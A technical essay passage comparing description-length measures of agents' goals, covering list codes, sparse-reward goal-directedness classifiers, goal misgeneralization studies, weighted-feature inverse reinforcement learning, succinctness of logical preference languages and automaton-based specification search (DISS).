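Among the 134 million tied rewards, "corner" has the fewest rewarded cells and the shortest description in the list code. Only the constant rewards, 0 everywhere and 1 everywhere, have shorter descriptions, at 6.0 bits each. Under either of them all four actions are equally good, so each observed move takes 2 bits to encode. The description of "corner" is 6 bits longer but saves 2 bits per move, so its total length equals theirs after three moves and is shorter from the fourth.

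"Corner" is also 26 bits shorter than "right column", which makes it about 69 million times as probable before any observation. In the earlier Python expressions, "right column" was 24 bits shorter than "corner", because Python can specify the column with a short comparison on one coordinate, while a list must include all eight cells.

The list code gives a column the same length as an equal number of scattered cells. Renaming the cells doesn't change the length of any list, so the length doesn't depend on which cells the agent can move between. One possible repair is to list runs of neighbouring cells. If we read the grid column by column, the right column is a single run, specified by its first and last cells at 6 bits each. But the top row, which is the same shape rotated, becomes eight separate runs of one cell.

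Lists also respond differently from tables to the choice of states, precision and domain, since these choices can alter the gaps between rewards:

- If the lamp splits the corner cell in two, "corner" grows from 12.0 to 17.1 bits and "right column" from 38.1 to 40.9, which reduces the gap by about 2 bits. Splitting a cell that never pays adds less than a tenth of a bit to "corner".
- If the list must also give an 8-bit value for each paying cell, "corner" grows by 8 bits and "right column" by 64. The gap widens from 26 to 82 bits, although all eight values in the column are the same.
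- If the reward depends on states and actions, "corner" has to list all four actions in (8,8) among 256 pairs, which takes 35.4 bits. Listing the four corresponding transitions among 16,384 takes 65.4 bits.

Potential shaping causes a more serious problem. The shaped version of "corner" described earlier, with its bonus for each step right, gives a nonzero reward to all 256 state-action pairs. With 8-bit values, the list for "corner" grows from 67 bits to 2,056. The two rewards are at opposite ends of the scale, even though no observer of an optimal agent could tell them apart.

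The conventional definition of a sparse reward also relies on counting. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines the density of a reward as the share of transitions whose reward exceeds a base value, usually zero. The reward is sparse if this share is far below 1, though there is no set threshold. Because the base can shift with the rewards, adding a constant to every reward leaves the density unchanged. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) objects that such counts measure how often rewards occur but not how they depend on earlier events, and proposes a definition based on automata instead.

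### Sparse rewards as a stand-in for short ones

Xu and Rivera based their measure of goal-directedness, published in October 2024, on sparse rewards because specifying rewards for a few transitions is much simpler than specifying them for all. They generate policies in three ways:

- Uniform policy sampling picks a random action for each state.
- Uniform reward sampling draws a random number between −1 and 1 as the reward for every transition, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
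- Uniform sparsity sampling first draws a number k between 1 and the number of transitions. It gives random rewards to k transitions and zero to the others, then finds a policy in the same way.

Uniform reward sampling corresponds to the fixed-format table, which gives every reward function the same description length. Uniform sparsity sampling chooses the rewarded transitions with the same probabilities as the list code, except that it always chooses at least one.

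The goal-directedness of a policy is its probability under one scheme divided by its probability under a less goal-directed one. Computing these probabilities directly would require going through every possible reward, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate half of the policies with each scheme and train the classifier to predict which scheme produced a given policy. If it assigns probability p to the more goal-directed scheme, the ratio is p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule. For example, a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4.

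The score also corresponds to a difference in surprisal. Ten states and four actions give 4^10 policies, about a million, so each has a surprisal of 20 bits under uniform policy sampling. A policy with a score of 4 is four times as likely under the scheme that starts from rewards, so its surprisal there is 18 bits. The method doesn't identify which reward the agent is pursuing, because it adds up the contributions of all rewards.

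The main experiment used 10,000 random environments of this size, with a discount rate of 0.9 and deterministic actions, including one in every state that kept the agent there. Xu and Rivera tried logistic regression and a small neural network as classifiers and found no significant difference between them. The most useful feature for telling whether a policy came from a sparse reward or from random choice was how often it stayed in place. Xu and Rivera show the accuracies in charts and report in the text that combining several features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04.

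This experiment compared sparse rewards with no rewards. To test whether sparsity itself makes a difference, the classifier has to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for uniform rewards, and it failed to do so. Xu, Ngo and Soto had reported that the two kinds of reward gave nearly equal results in these small environments. One likely reason is that k is uniform, so on average half of the transitions are still rewarded. Making the rewards much sparser also has a drawback, because if only one transition is rewarded, most policies are not optimal for any reward and their score is often zero.

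The structure of the environment also mattered. The researchers removed it by drawing the transition probabilities at random, then solved one such environment for 10,000 different rewards. The most common optimal policy appeared at most three times, about what 10,000 random draws from a million policies would produce. Sparser rewards did not make the distribution of optimal policies less even.

Xu and Rivera also used Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi has to deliver a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, which rewarded about 1% of the states, and 50 on uniform rewards. Classifiers could separate the two groups, but it is unclear what the classifiers had learned. Taxi's normal reward is fairly sparse, yet they rated policies trained on it as if they came from uniform rewards. In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the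 taxi got stuck in loops, and the ratings hardly changed. An earlier forum post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), had concluded from similar tests that the classifiers matched intuition. In their paper, Xu and Rivera call the Taxi tests inconclusive.

The last experiment, on Meta's language model Llama 2, rests on a looser analogy. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on mathematics problems, using the prediction error on either every token (a word or part of a word) or one random token per sequence. They called the one-token signal sparse. A classifier given the model's internal activations could identify the kind of training on a second set of problems, with an accuracy above 70% for the dense, every-token signal. It placed models trained on ten tokens per sequence between the two extremes, and it classed a model trained by direct preference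 optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse about 66% of the time.

These results show that the amount of feedback has a detectable effect on the model. They are weak evidence about goals, because the sparse and dense versions train the model towards the same correct tokens and differ only in how many of them count at each step. Xu and Rivera warn that the classifier may be detecting a side effect of fine-tuning.

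Xu and Rivera presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) responded in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so a classifier has no common pattern to find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This does not directly test Xu and Rivera's method, which uses policies or activations rather than weights. The small networks also classified data points rather than acting in an environment.

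Rajcic and Søgaard also asked how anyone could distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. With a list code, we can answer the corresponding question about cells by choosing the shorter list, but that preference for shorter lists comes from the code, not from the agent.

Later studies of language models have avoided the problem by fixing the goal in advance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a given task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to reach a marked square on grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and compared its moves with the shortest routes. In one variant the grid also contained a useless key.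 The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. If the only goal is the marked square, these moves are errors, but they look more like the effect of a second, weaker goal. A list of rewarded cells could not describe that second goal well, because a rewarded cell gives its reward on every visit and the model has no reason to pick up a key twice.

### Menus of single goals

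If exactly one cell is rewarded, the observer doesn't need to state k. The language becomes a set of single goals, and each goal's description length is the logarithm of the number of goals in the set. On the example grid, a set of all 64 cells gives "corner" a length of 6 bits. The other three rewards can't be described in this language, so their lengths are infinite.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) asked whether a triangle moving on a grid is better described as an agent with a goal or as a device that merely reacts. The grid contains a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon, and each possible goal is to reach one of them. The four goals are equally likely, so specifying one takes 2 bits. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That gives 24 possible situations with four responses each, so a table for a device without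 randomness would take 48 bits.

Agents in this model make mistakes at an unknown rate. Averaging over all possible rates with equal weight gives a surprisal that contains the same formula as the list code. Recording where m mistakes occurred among T actions takes log₂(T + 1) + log₂ C(T, m) bits, which is 12.0 bits for two mistakes in 20 actions. Additional bits specify which of the equally good or equally bad actions the agent took.

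When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was 9.9 bits shorter than the device description. It was 16.6 bits shorter when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was 28 bits shorter.

One run shows how much the result depends on which goals are listed. The triangle headed for the magenta balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. With the four fixed goals, the device description was 40 bits shorter than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, which adds at most log₂(t + 1) bits to the description of an agent that never changes its goal. For the same behaviour, the agent description was now 49 bits shorter than the device description.

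A similar omission may have affected another run, in which the triangle followed the walls and the device description won easily. Orseau and colleagues mention that one might be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but none of the four available goals concerns walls, so a good device description was compared only with unsuitable goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises a more general doubt about whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished in principle, even by an observer who starts with a well-defined class of each.

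In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to agents that remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal. On a 20 by 20 grid, their list of possible goals contains every square the agent can reach, plus the true goal. The list has at most 401 entries, so each takes at most about 8.6 bits to specify. The true goal needs its own entry because its position can change between runs, so no fixed square can represent it. This entry is treated as a primitive, so it takes no more bits to specify than a fixed square.

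The method distinguished the cases correctly. It gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent had produced the paths when they led to the goal or to the goal's old position. For paths that were random unless they crossed a memorised route, the probability was 7%. But Langosco and colleagues generated these paths themselves, and every goal they used was on the method's list of candidates.

The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained often seemed to learn goals that would have been hard to write as a list of rewarded states. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the agent later ignored coins placed elsewhere and kept going right. To check whether it was heading for the wall at the end, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through the wall in all 114 runs in which it got that far, which suggests that its goal was a direction.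 In a maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, so its goal seems to have been a colour.

In a third game, the agent received reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. After training with few keys, it collected far more keys than it could use. A list of squares cannot express the goal of collecting keys, since each key disappears once the agent has it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studied the same game, found it difficult to define a reward for what the agent was doing and instead reported the average number of keys it carried. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

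### Larger languages for agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues also considered replacing the small languages with universal ones. A device could then be any program, including one that contains a planner and a goal. Any agent could therefore be described as a device by adding at most the length of the planner, which acts as an interpreter for goals. This means the agent description can be shorter than the shortest device description by at most that length, however long the record. The reaction tables in the experiments cannot express a planner, so the difference in length has no such limit there.

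The speed prior can weaken the limit by penalizing a program for its running time as well as its length. Planning takes many steps, so a device that contains a planner receives a large penalty. But the agent description receives no penalty for planning, and Orseau and colleagues point out that everything may then look like an agent, provided that every device can be rewritten as a goal. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length penalty for goals, which changes the prior from 2^−L to 2^−2L. A device rewritten as a copying reward of about the same length would then receive twice the penalty it did before. They offer the factor of two as an example and do not derive it.

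Doubling the description lengths also changes the comparison between goals if their lengths differ. In the list code, it increases the advantage of "corner" over "right column" from 26 bits to 52, so the agent's behaviour would have to provide twice as much evidence to overturn it. On a menu with equal lengths, it makes no difference because every goal becomes longer by the same amount.

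## Weighted features and weighted logical formulas

A list of rewarded cells has to name all eight cells of the right column, although the single property x = 8 picks them out. Weighted features let a description use such properties. A feature is a function φ that assigns a number to each state, for instance 1 where x = 8 and 0 elsewhere. A linear reward is a weighted sum of n features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s).

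The designer supplies the features, and a description consists only of the weights. The features are therefore primitives, however complicated their definitions. A table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in all others.

### Measuring the weights

The simplest measure is the number of non-zero weights, k. The list code turns it into bits if features take the place of cells, and each non-zero weight then needs b more bits for its value:

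L(R) = log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) + kb.

Ng and Russell used a different measure in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the sum of the weights' absolute values. As the blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, they subtract λ times the sum of |R(s)| over all states from the total margin by which the best actions beat the next best. They reasoned that smaller rewards are simpler, and λ controls how much simplicity counts. In a table, the penalty leaves only a few states with a non-zero reward, because shrinking an entry always reduces the penalty by λ times the change. An entry stays non-zero only if it improves the margin by more than it adds to the penalty.

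Both terms of this objective double when the reward doubles, so it needs a cap on the size of rewards. If λ is so large that the penalty exceeds the gain for every nonzero reward, the zero reward is optimal.

The sum of absolute values can also serve as a description length. If each weight has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−λ|w|), its surprisal at a fixed precision is a constant plus about 1.44λ|w| bits. Ng and Russell's objective is still not a two-part score, because its margin between actions is not a surprisal.

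Counting the non-zero weights can rank reward functions differently from summing the weights. In a table, a reward of 8 in the corner has the same sum as a reward of 1 in each of the eight cells of the right column, but it has one non-zero entry instead of eight. The sum also depends on units. If a designer measures a distance feature in kilometres instead of metres, its weight must be 1,000 times larger to give the same reward, while the number of non-zero weights stays the same.

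### Rows and columns

The running example uses sixteen features, one for each row and one for each column of the grid. Each feature equals 1 in its own row or column and 0 elsewhere. If every weight is 0 or 1, a non-zero weight needs no further bits for its value. "Right column" has one non-zero weight among sixteen, which takes log₂ 17 + log₂ 16 = 8.1 bits, compared with 38.1 bits in the list code.

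"Corner" has no description in this language. Let c_x be the weight of column x and r_y the weight of row y, so that cell (x, y) pays c_x + r_y. In the two-by-two block at the top right, the diagonals must have equal sums:

R(7,7) + R(8,8) = c₇ + r₇ + c₈ + r₈ = R(7,8) + R(8,7).

"Corner" violates the equation, because the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. "Chessboard" also violates it, with 2 on one side and 0 on the other. More precise weights would not help, because the equation holds for any choice of weights.

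The same reasoning shows how few rewards with only the values 0 and 1 the language can express. If two columns had different weights and two rows did as well, the four cells where they cross would contain at least three different values. The cells with reward 1 must therefore make up whole rows or whole columns. Only 510 of the 2^64 possible 0/1 rewards meet this condition, and "scattered eight" is not one of them.

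The nearest substitute for "corner" gives weight 1 to both the top row and the right column. Its reward is 2 in the corner and 1 in the other fourteen cells of that row and column, and its description takes log₂ 17 + log₂ 120 = 11.0 bits. Along the observed path, it makes the same actions optimal as "corner". Its description is 2.9 bits longer than that of "right column", but it saves 0.58 bits on each press in the corner, so its score is lower from the fifth press onward. With 8-bit weights, its score would be lower only from the nineteenth press, because each extra feature adds a weight to describe.

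An agent placed at (8,1) climbs to the corner under both the substitute and "corner". The two differ in the middle of the grid. At (7,2), moving up and moving right are equally good under "corner", but moving right is better under the substitute because the agent immediately reaches a rewarded edge.

Larger weights remove even this difference. If column x has weight x and row y has weight y, the reward is x + y. Each useful move then raises the reward by 1 until the agent reaches the corner and stays there, so the best actions from every cell are exactly those for "corner". The language can therefore express a reward with the same optimal policies as "corner", although it cannot express "corner" itself. With 3-bit weights, the reward x + y takes 52.1 bits and the substitute takes 17.0. An observer who has seen only the path along the top row would choose the substitute.

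### Matching features without finding the reward

Someone who only wants to imitate an expert may not need the right weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the expert's reward is linear in known features. A policy's return is then a weighted sum of its feature totals, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature along the agent's path. If a learner's totals are close to the expert's, its return is also close to the expert's for any weights of limited size. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm brings the totals close in a small number of rounds, although it may never recover the expert's reward.

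The guarantee fails if the features cannot express the reward. Suppose an expert on the grid splits its time equally between (8,8) and (1,1), and a learner splits its time equally between (8,1) and (1,8). Both spend the same amount of time in each row and each column. Under "corner", the expert's average reward is 1/2 and the learner's is 0.

### Building features from data

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) relaxes the assumption that the designer knows the right features. The designer supplies a large collection of simple components, and its algorithm, FIRL, joins the relevant ones into logical conjunctions, such as "fast and near a police car".

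They tested it on a simulated highway with two kinds of expert driver. A "lawful" driver avoids speeding in the right lane, and an "outlaw" driver avoids speeding near police cars. They compared FIRL with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and with Maximum Margin Planning (MMP), another linear method. A further method, MMPBoost, starts from a linear reward and adds features by training decision trees. These are the results for the lawful driver:

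| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from expert's feature totals | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 |
| MMPBoost, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
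| random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did little better than the random baseline. One reason is that a sum of separate features cannot express what these drivers want. For the outlaw driver, whether going fast is good or bad depends on whether police are near. MMPBoost can express such combinations of features, but it did no better than MMP when it started from all the features. Levine and colleagues blame the many irrelevant features, which overwhelmed both methods.

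Starting MMPBoost from one well-chosen feature raised its average speed to match the expert's exactly. The match was misleading, because videos showed that MMPBoost still sometimes sped in the right lane.

Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put a prior directly on the conjunctions. Its surprisal acts as a description length with several parts:

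- A switch for each simple feature says whether any conjunction may use it. The prior can make most switches likely to be off.
- A table says which features belong to which conjunction. The number of conjunctions has no fixed limit, but a parameter makes large numbers improbable.
- Each feature in a conjunction appears either plain or negated with equal probability, which takes exactly 1 bit.
- The weights have their own prior.

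A conjunction that already contains many features is more likely to gain another, so extra conditions become cheaper as a conjunction grows.

One test used a 32 by 32 grid of coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 near colour 1 but away from colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. Choi and Kim's method used four features to describe the reward, while FIRL used 21. Choi and Kim's features can overlap, but FIRL allows only one constructed feature to apply in each state, so it must divide the grid into separate regions.

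Two of the four learned features were exactly the conditions in the true reward. The other two involved colour 3, which was irrelevant to the true reward but which the data had not ruled out. These two features distorted the values, so that the penalty, which should have been twice the size of the bonus, was about 2.2 times as large near colour 3 and 1.2 times as large away from it.

On a version of the highway task, FIRL failed to find good features and learned a reward very different from the true one. Choi and Kim's method came close to the true reward, but the method in Levine, Popović and Koltun's *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* did slightly better. It learns a smooth non-linear function of the supplied features and identifies which of them matter. Choi and Kim's rewards are easier to read because each one is a short list of formulas.

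Their last test used 500 real taxi trips in San Francisco on a network of 20,531 road segments. The simple features were the type of road, its speed limit, its number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and the angle of each turn. Choi and Kim's method predicted 86.3% of turns, compared with 85.0% for the best method that used the simple features separately and 77.1% for always taking the shortest path. Measured by distance, it predicted 48.7% of routes correctly, compared with 46.9% and 32.9%. Conjunctions added less than two percentage points once the designer had supplied sensible features. None of these methods could use information that no feature recorded, such as traffic.

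The learned descriptions were longer than necessary. One taxi feature applied to roads that were highways and not secondary streets, but the second condition was redundant because no road in the data could be both.

If the supplied features are inadequate, a language that needs longer descriptions can do better. In *Gridworld navigation*, a simulation from the econirl software project, the method that matched behaviour best ignored the deficient features and learned a table with one value for each state and action. Automatic feature selection is still a small field, and *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) describes the literature on learning compact reward structures as limited.

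### Weighted logical formulas

Economists and computer scientists who study preferences have proved how much the length of a description can differ between such languages. They describe an outcome by n propositions, each true or false. In *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals*, Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2009) attach a weight to each logical formula in a set, and an outcome's utility is the sum of the weights of the formulas true in it. Each formula is therefore a feature with the value 0 or 1. The size of a description is the number of times propositions occur in it plus the number of bits needed for the weights.

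Restricting the formulas gives different languages. If each formula is a single proposition or its negation, the language expresses exactly the utilities that satisfy

u(X ∪ Y) = u(X) + u(Y) − u(X ∩ Y),

where X and Y are sets of true propositions. This is the general form of the two-by-two test. Such utilities are easy to work with, since a program can find the best outcome in time proportional to the length of the description. With conjunctions of two propositions and weights of either sign, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. An observer pays for a richer language in computation, because working out the surprisal of an action requires knowing what would have been best.

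Conjunctions of any length can express every utility function, even without negation, but the descriptions can become enormous. Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, in *Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling*, consider a utility function that is 1 when all n propositions are false and 0 otherwise. With negation, it can be written as one formula of length n, "not p₁ and not p₂ and … and not pₙ", with weight 1.

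Without negation, the weights follow one by one. For two propositions, p and q:

1. When both are false, only the empty conjunction, which is always true, contributes. Its weight must be 1.
2. When only p is true, the total must be 0, so p has weight −1. The same holds for q.
3. When both are true, the weights so far add up to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so "p and q" has weight 1.

In general, a conjunction of j propositions has weight (−1)^j. When m propositions are true, the total is the sum of C(m, j)(−1)^j over all j, which equals (1 − 1)^m and is 0 whenever m is at least 1. No other weights work, because the weights of the smaller conjunctions determine the weight of each larger one. All 2^n conjunctions have non-zero weights, so for twenty propositions the description needs 1,048,576 terms, although a single formula could express the same function.

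The effect is already large on the grid. Write x − 1 and y − 1 in binary with three digits each, and let six propositions say which digits are 1. All six are true in the top right corner and all six are false in the bottom left. There are 64 conjunctions without negation and 729 with it, counting the empty one. If the weights can be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and so take 2 bits each, the lengths are as follows:

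| Reward | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| right column | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| corner (top right) | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| bottom left corner | 134.0 | 21.0 |
| chessboard | 33.3 | 31.5 |

Leaving out negation shortens the description of the top right corner by 7 bits but lengthens that of the bottom left by 113, although the two goals are mirror images. "Corner" and "right column" now have equal lengths in both languages, so the agent's first press in the corner is enough to put "corner" ahead of "right column".

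These gaps concern exact reward functions, but an observer may only need one that predicts the same actions. The reward −(x + y) leads an agent to the bottom left corner by the same routes as a reward given only in that cell. Written without negation, it needs seven terms, one for each binary digit of x and y and one for a constant, if weights of −4 are allowed. A succinctness gap between languages can therefore overstate how hard a goal is to describe.

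Negation is one of several causes of such gaps. Chevaleyre and colleagues also compared negation-free conjunctions with a list of every outcome that has a non-zero utility, and neither language is always shorter. A utility equal to the number of true propositions takes n conjunctions but 2^n − 1 list entries. A utility of 1 when exactly one proposition is true, and 0 otherwise, takes n list entries but 2^n − 1 conjunctions.

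Chevaleyre and colleagues conjectured that unrestricted formulas could be far shorter than conjunctions with negation, and Uckelman and colleagues later proved it. Their example is parity, which depends on whether the number of true propositions is odd or even. "Chessboard" is parity with two propositions, and an n-dimensional chessboard would need n. For n propositions, a single formula with at most n² literals (occurrences of propositions or their negations) expresses parity, while weighted conjunctions need at least 2^(c√n − 2) terms, for some constant c > 0 and large enough n.

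The proof splits the conjunctions by length. No matter how many conjunctions with fewer than c√n literals are used, together they give the wrong value for at least a quarter of the 2^n outcomes. Longer conjunctions have to correct these errors. Each is true in at most 2^(n − c√n) outcomes, so at least 2^(c√n − 2) longer conjunctions are needed.

All the gaps depend on long formulas. If each formula can contain at most k propositions, for a fixed k, there are only about n^k different formulas. Uckelman and colleagues showed that all the restricted languages are then equally succinct in their sense, which ignores polynomial differences. However, a goal involving more than k propositions at once may be inexpressible.

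*Expressive Power and Succinctness of Propositional Languages for Preference Representation* (Coste-Marquis, Lang and colleagues, 2004) studies orderings of outcomes instead of numerical utilities. It compares eight languages and finds that none is the most succinct. Weighted penalties can put all 2^n outcomes of n binary variables in a strict order with n goals, for instance by giving the goals penalties of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Another language ranks an outcome only by the most important goal it violates. It can distinguish at most one more level than it has goals, so the same ordering takes at least 2^n − 1 goals.

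### Charging for primitives

Whether these differences should count against a goal depends on which primitives a language includes without adding to the description length. If the designer supplies a second proposition, "not p", for every p, one conjunction is enough to describe the bottom left corner even without a negation sign, so six extra primitives remove a gap of more than a hundred bits.

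A fixed set of primitives does not affect comparisons within one language, because counting their definitions would add the same number of bits to every reward and leave the order unchanged. Adding a primitive after seeing the behaviour can affect comparisons. With a seventeenth feature for the cell (8,8), "corner" takes 8.3 bits in the row-and-column language, and "right column" rises from 8.1 to 8.3. A feature for the scattered eight cells would make "scattered eight" just as short.

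Counting the bits for the new definition restores the difference. If the list code supplies the definition, "corner" takes 12.0 + 8.3 = 20.3 bits and "scattered eight" takes 46.3, excluding the few bits needed to signal that a definition follows. The highway experiment shows how such information can go uncounted. Levine and colleagues started MMPBoost from the feature for speed 1 because other algorithms had wrongly driven at that speed. They reported this, but a count of non-zero weights would not include what they had learned from those failures.

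Counting a definition's full length for each goal can also overstate the description length if several goals share the definition. Levine and colleagues point out that constructed features let a reward transfer to any new environment where the simple components still make sense. A 12-bit definition used in ten environments adds an average of 1.2 bits to each.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues describe a similar saving within a single description. A new variable can stand for a long formula, so that the description states the formula once and then uses the variable. One of the languages they study sorts goals by priority and compares how many goals each outcome satisfies at each level. Another consists of statements such as "other things being equal, I prefer a to b". Some orderings that are short in the first language provably have no short translation into the second over the same variables,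 but they do have one when the translation may introduce new variables. Coste-Marquis and colleagues include the definitions of the new variables in the description, so these definitions add to its length and the saving comes from reuse.

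## Automata inferred from demonstrations

The languages considered so far assign a reward to a cell, or to an action in a cell, regardless of how the agent got there. But some goals depend on the agent's history. For example, a robot might have to reach a recharging tile without touching lava and, if it has stepped in water, dry off before it recharges. Reaching the recharging tile is a success if the robot is dry and a failure if it is wet, so no single reward for that tile is correct in both cases.

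*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) inferred this task from an agent's behaviour, using finite automata as the representation language. A year later, an overlapping group inferred it again on the same grid, but used several small automata instead of one and got a different answer.

### Goals with a memory

A deterministic finite automaton reads a sequence of symbols and remembers only which of its states it is in. Each state has one transition for every symbol, leading to the next state. A sequence counts as a success if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. For the robot, the symbols are the colours of the tiles it visits: red for lava, yellow for recharging, blue for water and brown for drying. This automaton expresses the task:

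| State | Red | Yellow | Blue | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry (start) | failed | recharged | wet | – |
| wet | failed | failed | – | dry |
| recharged (accepting) | failed | – | – | – |
| failed | – | – | – | – |

A dash means the state stays the same. Descriptions leave out such transitions, so this automaton has four states and seven transitions to describe.

Water has no effect in the automaton once the robot has recharged, so the rule about drying off applies only once. Requiring the robot to dry off before every recharge would take a fifth state, for a robot that has recharged and is wet again, and 11 transitions.

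An automaton that outputs rewards is known as a reward machine. *DeepDFA* (2026) explains that the reward again depends only on the present if the agent tracks the machine's state as well as its own position. For the four-state automaton on a grid of 64 cells, a table with 256 entries could therefore hold the rewards, but it would leave out how the machine's state changes from step to step. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that traditional inverse reinforcement learning needs to know in advance which parts of the history matter. An automaton's description length includes that knowledge, whereas a table takes it as a primitive.

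### Searching by relabelling paths

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues distinguish a task's concept, the set of complete paths that count as success, from its representation, a description of that set such as an automaton. Only the representation, which an encoding turns into a string of bits, has a size.

Their search, known as DISS, looks for the task φ with the lowest value of

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · h(φ),

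where h(φ) is the surprisal of the demonstrations for an agent pursuing φ. With the weight θ set to 1, as in the experiments, this is the two-part score. The model of the agent is as random as it can be while still succeeding with a given probability. Without wind, it would make every successful path e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as every failing one at the setting that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used.

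There are infinitely many automata, and a small change to one can alter the task completely, so the search cannot adjust an automaton gradually. DISS instead guesses which paths the agent would regard as successes and failures:

1. A solver lists the 20 smallest automata consistent with the labelled paths so far. DISS picks one at random, with smaller ones more probable. In the first round there are no labelled paths.
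2. A planner works out how an agent with this task would behave and how surprising the demonstrations would be.
3. DISS looks for a path that departs from a demonstration and would make the demonstration less surprising if its label changed from success to failure, or the reverse.
4. It adds this path with its new label and starts again. It sometimes accepts a worse automaton, to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best so far.

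The third step relies on a derivative. Let V be the total value of all the paths that leave the demonstration at a particular point. For each choice the agent made, raising V changes the surprisal at a rate equal to

P(leaving at that point, before the choice) − P(leaving at that point, after the choice).

If the alternatives are other actions the agent could have taken at that moment, the second probability is zero because the agent has already chosen. The rate is then positive, so DISS can reduce the surprisal by relabelling a successful alternative as a failure. If the alternatives come from chance events just after the action, such as a gust of wind, they are more probable once the agent has acted. The rate is then usually negative, and relabelling one of these paths as a success makes the action look less risky.

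The test used an 8 by 8 grid. The agent could move in four directions, but wind pushed it down with probability 1/32 at each step. In one demonstration, the agent went straight to the recharging tile. In the other, it tried to move left, slipped into water, visited a drying tile, and then headed down. The planner considered paths of up to 15 steps.

Suppose the current automaton requires only recharging and avoiding lava. The wet agent could have gone directly to the recharging tile, so its detour to the drying tile is surprising. DISS labels the direct path a failure, and the next automaton has to reject it. The drying rule enters the description through this process, without being specified in advance.

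Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, they gave DISS both demonstrations in full and let it choose any automaton over the four colours. In the second, they gave it only the unfinished path through the water, but specified in advance that the task included recharging and avoiding lava. Another version of the paper *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* measures size in transitions between different states instead of bits, and by that measure this prior knowledge halves the size of the true task.

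DISS found low-scoring automata sooner than listing automata by size or choosing the departure point at random. With the prior knowledge, it needed fewer than six rounds. In both versions, it learned that the agent has to dry off between water and recharging. Without the prior knowledge, it also learned, after about 15 rounds, that touching lava is an irreversible failure. But the learned automata did not exactly match the true one.

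DISS has to generate its own examples of failure because the demonstrations contain only attempts at success. A one-state automaton that accepts every sequence is consistent with any set of successes, and no automaton is smaller. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) instead treats every demonstration as a success and has the user describe part of the task in advance, through a safety formula that rules out a potentially infinite set of sequences.

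### One automaton or several

In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) kept DISS but replaced the single automaton with a conjunction of smaller ones. A conjunction accepts a sequence only if every automaton in it does.

A conjunction can be much shorter than a single automaton, which needs a separate state for every combination of partial progress. In one of their examples, an agent has to observe one colour before another and, in parallel, a third before a fourth. The single automaton for this task has nine states. An automaton for just one of the orderings can have three states (nothing yet, first colour seen, both seen in order) and two transitions, so the conjunction has four transitions. The single automaton has 12, because it repeats each of those four for all three states of the other ordering.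 With k such orderings over separate colours, a single automaton needs 3^k states and a conjunction needs 3k in total.

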